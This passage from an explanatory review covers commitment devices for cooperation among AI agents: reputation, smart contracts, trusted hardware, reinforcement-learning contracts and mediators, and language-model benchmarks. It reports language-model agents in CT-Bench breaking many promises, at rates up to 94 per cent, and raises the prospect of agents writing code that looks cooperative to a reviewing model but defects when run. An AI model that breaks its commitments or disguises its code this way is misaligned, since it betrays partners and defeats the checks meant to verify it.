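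This cycle explains why agents, surprisingly, cooperated somewhat less when the benefit was very large compared with the joining cost. Each time a cautious agent wrongly turns down an honest partner, it loses b − 1 − ε. A larger benefit or a lower joining cost increases this loss, so trusting agents spread faster and attract more false committers. Krellner and Han suggest that people might therefore gain from spending more on a commitment than it requires, for instance on an extravagant wedding. Agents in the model cannot choose how much to spend, so it doesn't show whether such spending would last.

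### Poor observation and replaceable identities

In the model, every agent sees every game, which is unlikely in a large population. Krellner and Han leave open whether cooperation would survive if observers missed some games or were wrong about whether a commitment had formed. They expect either problem to harm the reputations of honest agents and improve those of defectors.

Missed observations slow the loss of trust. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any given game and always judges correctly what it sees. A false committer whom everyone trusts at first is still trusted by 90 per cent of the population after its first breach, and it has to break seven commitments before fewer than half trust it. An honest agent stays trusted whether or not others see its games, but it will meet many partners whose record it doesn't know.

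Gossip could fill some of these gaps, but it can be false. Krellner and Han point out that false committers might benefit from spreading rumours about honest agents, because honest agents would depend more on them if fewer other partners were willing to commit.

Reputation also requires agents to keep the same identity. Since everyone in the model is trusted at first, a false committer that could start each game under a new name would always be trusted. It would earn b − ε against a cautious complier, which is 1 more than it would earn by complying. It would therefore gain by cheating whenever getting a new identity reduced its payoff by less than 1. Online, one party can often create many identities at almost no cost, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) consider it impractical to rely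 on identity checks for software agents, because these agents are more susceptible to Sybil attacks than people are.

Distrusting newcomers would remove the advantage of a new name, but honest newcomers would struggle to get a first chance. In Krellner and Han's model, an agent that nobody trusts can recover only if it meets someone who joins every commitment. Another option is to charge for entry, so that an honest agent pays once but a cheat pays again each time it wants a clean record. A refundable deposit would have the same effect, but someone would have to decide when to return it.

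### Letting a program carry out the agreement

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers so that no single operator controls it. The program can hold digital assets and release them when the conditions in its code are met. Sun and colleagues describe smart contracts as commitment devices that people and trading software already use, with up to billions of dollars at stake.

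Suppose two agents each own a digital token that is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other. If they agree to exchange tokens by sending them separately, they face the prisoner's dilemma used so far, since each would rather receive a token and keep its own. A smart contract can collect both tokens and swap them, or, if only one arrives, return it to its owner. Neither agent can then cheat, and neither needs to know anything about the other's character.

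This works because the entire exchange takes place inside the system that runs the contract. Suppose instead that the agents are farmers who have each promised to repair part of a shared canal. The contract can hold their deposits, but it can't repair the canal or detect whether the farmers have done so. It has to rely on a report from a sensor or an inspector.

A farmer who would lose a deposit of 1.5 for doing no work would pay up to 1.5 for a false report. The contract carries out its instructions whether or not the report is true. Sun and colleagues likewise distinguish the credibility of a commitment from the accuracy of its inputs.

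Even when the action is a computation, others need a way to check that the agent performed it as promised. Cryptographic proofs can show that a program ran correctly without revealing its data or requiring anyone to run it again. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023 that producing such proofs made small neural networks, up to the size of GPT-2, take 10 to 20 times as long to run.

Most systems at the time therefore treated agents as compliant by default and penalised those caught cheating. This takes fewer resources, but a penalty fixed in advance fails if the gain from cheating turns out to be unusually large. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which people exploited this kind of imbalance and caused losses of $20 million.

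### What trusted hardware can verify

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer chip that not even the computer's operator should be able to read or alter. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists three guarantees: it keeps data confidential, protects code from tampering, and produces a cryptographic statement of which program is running. The last, called remote attestation, lets an agent check its partner's program from a distance before making a commitment.

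Trusted hardware is much faster than cryptographic proof, but users have to trust the chip's design. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which running large language models confidentially on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduced performance by less than 7 per cent. Attackers have extracted secrets from sealed environments by measuring how long operations took or observing which parts of memory a program used. Careful programming can prevent some of these leaks.

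Attestation confirms only that a particular program is running, not that the program is fair or that its inputs are true. It also doesn't restrict what the owner does elsewhere. If a company runs an approved pricing program on sealed hardware, its managers can still call a competitor to fix prices.

Trusted hardware does make one unusual commitment possible, the commitment to forget. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer won't pay for a secret without inspecting it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. A human buyer could promise to forget the secret, but couldn't prove having forgotten it. Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer instead send a software agent to inspect the secret inside a sealed environment. If the agent declines to buy, the environment deletes everything the agent has learned.

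Forgetting is also useful in bargaining, where agents may hold out for a long time to build a reputation for toughness. An agent that verifiably forgets earlier offers cannot do this. But forgetting would undermine the system in Krellner and Han's model, where agents comply because others remember what they did.

### Programs that are hard to read, and operators who cheat

Verifying which program an agent runs is useful only if others can tell what the program will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that this is impractical for agents controlled by neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers with no clear individual meaning. Ordinary source code is easier to read, but no general method can determine what every possible program will do.

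Lin and colleagues have agents write their strategies as source code, which a language model reads to write a reply. This brings program equilibrium closer to practice, since two programs no longer need identical texts to recognise each other as cooperative. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together, but agents have little reason to deceive each other in these settings. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent could gain by writing code that looks cooperative to a language model but defects when it runs, and these results provide little evidence of how well the method would detect such code.

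Agents may also change their programs after others have inspected them. A smart contract with fixed code prevents this, and attestation can reveal a change if the other agents check again just before they act. Neither helps if an agent can still overrule its program.

The people who operate a commitment device can also take advantage of it. On a blockchain, an operator decides the order in which transactions take effect and can see what others have committed to do before their commitments become final. Suppose an agent commits to buying an asset for any price up to 110, and the asset currently costs 100. The operator can buy it first and resell it to the agent for 110. The commitment has worked as written, but the operator has taken the agent's gain. Sun and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and the auctioneer, who sees all the bids, adds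 a fake one just below the highest.

Operators can also collude with participants. Some methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require each agent to know how the others are trained. Companies may not want to reveal this, so they might ask an intermediary to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues warn that the intermediary could take bribes to give false information, and would risk little if no single agent could prove the cheating. Spreading control over many operators reduces this danger, but someone still decides which transactions go through and when.

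### Cases the contract did not foresee

No contract covers every possible event. Schlegel and Sun cite incomplete terms and costly enforcement as weaknesses of legal contracts. A program avoids much of the enforcement cost but can make incomplete terms more harmful, because it applies its rules even to cases that its writers didn't foresee.

Suppose a flood keeps one of the farmers from reaching the canal. A court might excuse the missed repair, but a smart contract without a rule for floods will take the farmer's deposit, even if the other farmer would have been happy to wait.

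This risk affects the decision to join. Suppose that two honest agents would earn 1 − ε/2 each from a commitment, but each has a probability p of losing a deposit d through some unforeseen event. Joining is then better than mutual defection only if

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-pd>0$$

With a joining cost of 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of such an event, a deposit of 1.5 reduces each agent's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.6. A deposit of 8 would deter more cheating, but would also leave honest agents better off not joining.

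The parties could allow someone to amend the contract or pause it in an emergency. That person could then excuse a farmer after a flood, but could also be bribed to excuse one who had not done the work. If changes require both parties' consent, neither can cheat the other by rewriting the terms. But after a flood, the farmer who stands to receive the deposit could demand payment for agreeing to give it back.

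## Reinforcement-learning agents with commitment devices

Agents in the evolutionary models copy strategies that others already use, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to find its own strategy by trial and error. It starts by acting more or less at random and gradually shifts towards actions that have brought it more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers can use such agents to test whether a commitment device still works when the agents have to learn how to use it.

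### Why separately trained agents defect

Suppose Ann cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. Ann's expected reward is 2q − p, so she earns more by lowering p whatever Bob does. Her training therefore lowers p, and Bob's training lowers q for the same reason.

Both agents learn at the same time, so each faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives this as another reason why independent learners often become greedy and defect.

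Repeating the game doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), pairs of selfish learners converged to mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma too. A large population also converged to defection when all its members learned at the same speed. When their speeds varied, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

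### Contracts that transfer reward

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation before the game. One agent proposes a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what they do. The others accept or refuse. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically during the game. Otherwise, the agents play without a contract.

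For example, a contract could make a defector pay the other agent 1.5. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is now dominant, as it would be with any payment above 1. If both defect, the two payments cancel out.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the set of contracts an agent may propose is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts is socially optimal, meaning that the agents earn the highest possible total reward. The set must include contracts with transfers that depend on the agents' actions and the state of the game, and that are large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating. The theorem also assumes that everyone can observe the full state and that only one agent makes proposals.

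The proposer's own greed is what makes the outcome efficient. Suppose Ann makes the proposal. If Bob refuses, both defect and he gets 0, so he will accept anything better than that. Ann can therefore keep almost everything the two earn together, and she does best by making that total as large as possible. She could propose that Bob pay her 1 whatever happens, and that a defector also pay the other agent 1.5:

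| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |

Both cooperate, and Ann gets 2 while Bob gets 0. If Bob might refuse because he gains nothing, Ann can ask for slightly less than 1. So the theorem guarantees an efficient outcome, but the proposer takes the whole gain. In Okada's bargaining model, Bob could refuse and later make his own proposal. Here he can only accept or refuse, and Christoffersen and colleagues show that their theorem no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

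### Training agents to use contracts

Learning to negotiate is hard because a good contract can look bad at first. If Ann and Bob haven't yet learned that the contract penalizes defecting, they will both defect under it and see no reason to accept it again. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore train agents in two stages, using a method called multi-objective contract augmentation learning (MOCA). The agents first play under many randomly chosen contracts until they know how to act under each. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

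The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs of each. They used single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Agents with contracts generally earned more in total than agents trained separately without them.

However, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the designers fixed these contracts' payment condition in advance, and the agents learned only the amount.

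Later work has automated more of the search for a contract, but people still set the contract's form. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which five harvesters benefit if others do the cleaning. An outside designer chooses how many cleaners to recruit and how heavily to tax the harvesters to pay them. After trying 20 contracts, the search selected one with five cleaners and a tax rate of 0.04. A harvester's return rose from 30 to 50. As in Ann's contract, the agents who had to be persuaded got little more than the minimum they would accept, since a cleaner's return was 0.28 and cleaners would accept zero.

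### A mediator that acts for its members

Ivanov and colleagues keep the agents' rewards unchanged and add a mediator, a program that chooses the moves of every agent that commits to it. The other agents act for themselves. The mediator learns alongside the agents to maximise its members' total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to cooperate if both agents committed and to defect if only one did. Both agents then committed about 96 per cent of the time. Without the mediator, they cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time.

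With three agents, there is again an incentive to stay outside. Suppose each agent can contribute 1 to a public good that gives every agent two thirds of each contribution. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for only two members, they gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3, so the third agent gains more by staying out than by joining.

The constrained mediator removes this advantage by contributing less often for incomplete groups. If it contributes for two members only three quarters of the time, the outsider expects a gain of 1, the same as from joining. This deters free riding, but if someone still stays out, it also lowers the members' expected gain from 1/3 to 1/4. In training, the mediator learned to contribute for groups of two about 77 per cent of the time.

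The constraint mattered much more in larger groups. In this table, reward is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agents | Committed, plain mediator | Reward | Committed, constrained mediator | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 66% | 0.65 | 92% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.01 | 93% | 0.82 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated public goods game with three agents, the reward with the plain mediator was 0.15 when agents could leave after every step and 0.96 when each commitment lasted ten steps. A longer commitment has to benefit its members only on average over the whole period, so they can accept a loss at some steps.

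### Propose, commit, act

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use neither payments nor a mediator. In their Markov commitment games, agents go through three stages at every step:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Everyone sees the combined plan, and each agent accepts or refuses it.
3. If all accept, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, all agents choose their actions freely.

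This is a joint commitment, so it works much like the conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues. But agents reveal only what they propose to do now, not how they would respond to every commitment the other might make.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma when agents can make binding commitments. Suppose Ann and Bob both propose to cooperate, accept any plan in which the other cooperates, refuse any plan in which the other defects, and defect if there is no agreement. Each earns 1. If Ann instead proposes to defect, or proposes to cooperate but then refuses the plan, there is no agreement and Bob defects, so she gets at most 0. She can't accept the plan and then defect, because the environment makes the agreed move for her.

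Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it was with the conditional action K. If Bob always proposes to defect, Ann gains nothing by proposing to cooperate, because she would have to refuse the combined plan.

### Learning from the effect of a proposal

How would an agent learn to make cooperative proposals? Suppose Bob proposes cooperation, Ann accepts every plan, and both defect without an agreement. If Ann also proposes cooperation, Bob accepts with probability x. If she proposes to defect, he accepts with probability y. When Ann proposes cooperation with probability p, she expects

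$$p\,x+2(1-p)\,y$$

Raising p therefore benefits Ann only if x is greater than 2y. Early in training, Bob might accept each plan half the time, so Ann would do better to propose defection. But he loses 1 whenever he accepts that plan and she defects, so he learns to refuse it. Once he accepts it less than half as often as he accepts mutual cooperation, Ann gains by proposing cooperation.

An ordinary learner can discover this only from the rewards that follow its proposals. Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, lets Ann calculate it from Bob's commitment policy. She works out how a small change in her proposals would alter his willingness to accept, and how that would affect her own reward. Agents have direct access to each other's policies in one version, but must estimate them in the decentralised version.

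Zhu and colleagues also test a mutual-benefit constraint, which they call incentive compatibility. It penalises agents during training if their proposed plan would leave anyone worse off than having no agreement. If Ann proposes to defect while Bob cooperates, Bob would get −1 instead of 0, so the penalty steers her away from that plan even before he has learned to refuse it. A plan for both to defect incurs no penalty, because they would get the same payoffs without an agreement.

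Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint doesn't sacrifice self-interest, because agents can still refuse any plan. That is true of the decision to commit, but the constraint also makes Ann adjust her proposals to avoid losses for Bob. So agents trained with it don't cooperate purely because of selfish learning.

### How the methods compared

Zhu and colleagues compared their agents with three kinds of baseline: agents trained independently with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm; agents with Ivanov and colleagues' mediator, in both its plain and constrained versions; and agents trained with MOCA. They averaged each learning curve over ten runs with different random seeds.

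In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect without an agreement. The decentralised version learned the same behaviour, but with larger swings during training. The trained agents refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed defection, but would accept a plan in which they defected and the partner cooperated. The plain mediator came second. The constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of future reward and a shifting training objective. Independent agents and those trained with MOCA soon always defected.

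The next test was a 16-step game on a line of four positions, with the two agents starting at opposite ends. At each step, an agent gains 1 for every position it has advanced towards the other's end, and the other agent loses 2. If both stay at their starting positions, each gets 0; if both advance all the way, each loses 3 per step. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to stay at their starting positions, while none of the baselines did.

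A third game requires commitments that last for several steps:

| | Other yields | Other insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Insist** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Insisting is the dominant strategy, and no single-step plan makes both agents better off than the 0 they get when both insist. But if they take turns yielding, each averages 0.5 per step. The agent that yields first needs to know that the other will yield next, so a plan has to cover at least two steps. When Zhu and colleagues allowed such plans, their agents learned to alternate and earned much more than the baselines. It isn't clear whether the mediator in this comparison could also bind agents for several steps, an ability that helped greatly in Ivanov and colleagues' own experiments.

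### Everyone agrees, but not everyone contributes

Zhu and colleagues also trained groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents to play a public goods game with a multiplication factor of 1.5, this time using five seeds and the mutual-benefit constraint. Agents in groups of every size accepted the combined plan more than 99 per cent of the time, but training took 4 hours with two agents and 32 hours with ten.

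Such high agreement might suggest that everyone contributed, but the rewards show otherwise. Each contribution of 1 adds 0.5 to the group's total, so the total reveals the average number of contributors. (The paper's formula omits dividing the pot among the agents. The results fit the usual version of the game, which does divide it.)

| Agents | Total reward | Maximum | Average number of contributors | Fewest for whom contributing pays |
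| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.997 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.659 | 5 | 7.3 | 7 |

In the larger groups, some agents apparently proposed to contribute nothing, and the others accepted. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gains 0.2 and the fifth agent gains 1.2. The contributors have no selfish reason to refuse, because refusing would leave them with nothing. But if one of them also proposed to contribute nothing, the remaining three would refuse, because the plan would lose them 0.1 each. The number of contributors therefore settles at the smallest profitable group, as the strict equilibrium also predicted in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment.

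Requiring everyone to accept a plan doesn't prevent free-riding here, because agents can write their own free-riding into the plan. The people in Amsterdam could only join on the same terms as everyone else, and they often gave up a profit rather than let someone stay outside. Agents trained only on their own reward accept a plan that lets others free-ride as long as they gain something from it, because inequality itself doesn't lower their reward.

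### Why the contract method collapsed

MOCA's failure in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with the theorem that mutual defection is not an equilibrium when the contract space is rich enough. The theorem applies to agents that already know what would happen under each contract. Learning agents may not find a good contract, and a richer contract space gives them more to search through.

Suppose a contract can set a separate transfer between Ann and Bob, of up to 2 in either direction, for each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents try contracts at random, only about one in 190 makes cooperation dominant for both. If a designer instead fixes the form in advance, so that a defector pays the other agent some amount between −2 and 2, one contract in four works, since any payment above 1 is enough.

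Christoffersen and colleagues used contract spaces of this simpler kind in their experiments, each with a single number to learn and a form suited to the game. Zhu and colleagues say MOCA collapsed because it had neither such a contract space nor hand-crafted rules, and without them the agents found no contract that both would accept. Their result therefore shows how much MOCA depends on its designer, but it isn't evidence against the theorem or contracts in general.

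In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the contract work, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of contract space as a similar trade-off. They prove that richer spaces allow higher welfare, even when agents can observe only part of the game, but agents have to explore more to benefit from them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let language models write the terms instead of designing the space by hand.

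Markov commitment games also succeed partly because there are few possible plans. The prisoner's dilemma has only four, and one of them is mutual cooperation. The tradeoff is that agents can't pay each other. Two firms that need to adopt different technologies could agree on who takes which, but they could compensate the firm with the worse role only by taking turns.

### Agents that can break their word

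Neither contracts nor Markov commitment games allow false committers. An agent may defect under a contract, but the payment then goes through automatically. In a Markov commitment game, an agent can't defect once everyone has accepted a plan to cooperate. Experiments with these devices therefore test which agreements agents propose and accept, not whether they comply.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) lets agents break agreements. Four identical simulated countries play for 70 years. Each year, every country can promise another some effort to reduce methane emissions and request some in return. The countries accept or refuse these offers and then choose what to do. A country that does less than it agreed pays a fixed penalty.

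Without a penalty, the agreements did little to prevent free-riding. The researchers ran each setting three times and got these ranges, with penalties left out of the total reward:

| Penalty | Broken commitments | Total reward | Average effort in accepted offers, per country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −89.50 to −88.15 | – |
| Low | 5–15 of 69 | −85.86 to −85.10 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | 0 | −85.57 to −85.25 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
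| High | 0 | −88.53 to −85.71 | 0 to 0.32 |

For comparison, a fixed policy in which all four countries made the same effort gave a total of −87.12. Even the low penalty improved on that, although countries still broke some commitments. The medium and high penalties both stopped violations, but under the high penalty countries avoided ambitious commitments, and at least one accepted no offers.

Learning agents sometimes try actions at random, so they can break a commitment by accident and be penalized. The size of the penalty therefore matters to them, although in theory it wouldn't matter to an agent that always complies. A high penalty makes these accidents worse, and agents can avoid them by refusing offers. This probably explains why the countries agreed to less, just as a large deposit can deter honest agents who might lose it through an event the contract didn't cover. The sizes of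 these effects are uncertain because each setting was run only three times.

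## Language-model agents with contracts and mediators

A large language model, a program that is trained on text and responds in words, can read the rules of an unfamiliar game, propose an agreement and start playing at once. It doesn't need the practice that a reinforcement-learning agent needs before using a commitment device. Researchers can therefore give the same language model several devices and compare the results.

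### Four dilemmas and five mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and ran nearly every combination of models three times. The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma used so far, with 1 added to every payoff;
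- a public goods game with three agents and a multiplication factor of 1.5;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earn each seller that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays, so both end up at 2;
- a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but the partner earns 20 by keeping everything.

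Under repetition, agents kept the same partner, had an 80 per cent chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, agents could delegate their move to a mediator, whose action depended on how many had delegated. Contracts set a payment between the agents for each action and took effect only if everyone signed.

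Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The agents then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. They could not break a commitment once they had made it, so this part of the experiment tests whether agents join, not whether they comply.

### What the theorem guarantees

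Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under these mechanisms. If every agent prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each deliver that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. For the simpler version of reputation, and for agents who see only recent rounds, the proof gives only a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that agents wouldn't want to carry out.

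The proof for contracts uses a contract that makes everyone pay each cooperator more than any gain from defecting. As in the reinforcement-learning contracts, the payments make cooperation dominant, and they cancel out if everyone cooperates. Everyone proposes this contract, approves no other, and defects if it fails to take effect.

Like the commitment folk theorem, this result doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else rejects every contract and defects, an agent gains nothing by signing, because a contract needs every signature. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms.

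### How the mechanisms compared

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
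| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, but this isn't true of language models in general. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that each of twelve models either never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or cooperated far more often than people, who do so 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

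Contracts outperform mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game. If only two agents contribute in that game, each gets back 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 and just breaks even, so it makes sense for a mediator to contribute only if all three agents delegate. If one agent stays out, the group loses the whole gain. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes identified delegation as the dominant choice but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Contracts also need everyone's consent, but the models signed them more reliably than they delegated.

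Reputation did worst, and showing agents more of the record made it do worse. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In Krellner and Han's model, reputation works because all observers judge agents by a shared rule, and only on what they do within a commitment. The language models had no shared rule and no commitments to judge, so when they saw that a partner had defected, they had to work out whether it had been cheating or protecting itself from a cheat.

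### What happens when better-earning models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population that starts with equal shares of each model and in which models that earn more become more common. The average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where agents keep changing partners. GPT-4o helps to explain the difference. It becomes rare both without a mechanism, because the other models exploit its cooperation, and under mediation, because it loses points by failing to delegate. Under mediation, its decline helps the remaining models to cooperate.

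This simulation changes only the mix of models, and each model keeps playing as it did in the experiment. It therefore can't show whether someone could build a new model that profits from badly written contracts. There was some room to profit this way in the public goods game with contracts. Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The results varied widely between runs, but they show that a contract that raises the total can still leave a signatory worse off.

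### The contracts and mediators that models wrote

Most of the proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant. They did so 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 50 to 67 per cent for every model except Claude, which reached 83 per cent. This may be because contracts in the trust game need much larger payments. The partner gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the contract must pay at least 10 more for cooperating than for defecting, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

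In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. But one good proposal was often enough for the group, and in most settings at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried a stag hunt in which players who hunt stag together get 5 each. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation and only 4.33 with contracts. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, which averaged 3.53 each under them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

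The size of the payment could also matter. In the stag hunt used so far, someone who hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of the 3 from hunting hare. A contract that makes hare hunters pay their partner 2 would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but here hunting hare together remains an equilibrium unless the payment is above 3. Reputation doesn't require setting a payment, because a stag hunter only has to believe that its partner will also hunt stag.

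### Commitments that prevent bank runs

A bank run resembles a stag hunt with many hunters. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of one model. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. To pay for withdrawals, the bank soon has to sell assets for 0.85 that would later have been worth 1.131. It becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of their 15 units, which leaves those who stayed with about 0.84 per unit. A depositor choosing between withdrawing now and staying to the end should therefore stay if it is at least 59 per cent confident the bank will survive.

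The study also covers lenders who decide whether to renew a borrower's loans, and backers of a project that needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. In each case, it compares three kinds of commitment to leave money in place: those the bank, borrower or founder pays for, those it requests without payment, and those agents make by forming a coalition themselves. Agents must give notice before leaving an unpaid commitment. The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower met all its debts or the project went ahead.

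| | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid | Coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Loans | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Paying helped the bank less than might be expected because the bank owed the money it promised, which brought it closer to insolvency. It made few paid offers, and they secured an average of 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 in coalitions. Across all settings, simulations in which agents committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when they committed 10 per cent or less. Part of this may be because agents who could make commitments also learned sooner what others were doing.

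The effect of a coalition varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the bank in all five simulations without commitments and saved it in all five with a coalition. The two versions of GPT-5.6 saved it in only one of their ten simulations with a coalition. The figures for individual models are rough because each model had only five simulations per setting.

### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

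CT-Bench, a benchmark by Wyse and colleagues, lets agents break their promises. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue ones, and each has 2 green chips. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. An agent that fails to reach it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the two can earn at most 70 points each.

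On 20 of the 80 boards each agent can finish alone, on 20 each needs the other's chips, and on 40 only Blue needs help. Agents can promise to pay for a partner's later moves, but the promises aren't binding. An agent that already has what it needs saves 5 points each time it refuses to pay.

Six models played against copies of themselves and broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Llama Maverick, 23 for GPT-4.1, 39 for Qwen3-235B, 53 for Llama Scout and 94 for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures may not have been deliberate, because an agent can run out of the chips it needs to keep a promise.

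Before moving, agents could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract. A tile contract lists squares that one agent will pay for on the other's behalf, and a program makes the payments. A points contract divides the points for finishing. A natural-language contract also covers squares, but the negotiation itself serves as the contract, and a separate language model reads it to decide whether it covers each move. The table gives joint reward as a share of the maximum.

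| Contract | Joint reward | Both finished, all boards | Both finished, boards where each needs the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 61% |
| Tile contract | 0.89 | 79% | 79% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% | – |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 46% |

Points contracts hardly helped. They gave an agent a reason to want its partner to finish, but they didn't bind it to pay for the partner's moves.

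### Why natural-language contracts did worse than none

The terms of the natural-language contracts were about as good as those of the tile contracts. On boards where each agent needed the other, both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game. The model that interpreted the natural-language contracts wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves.

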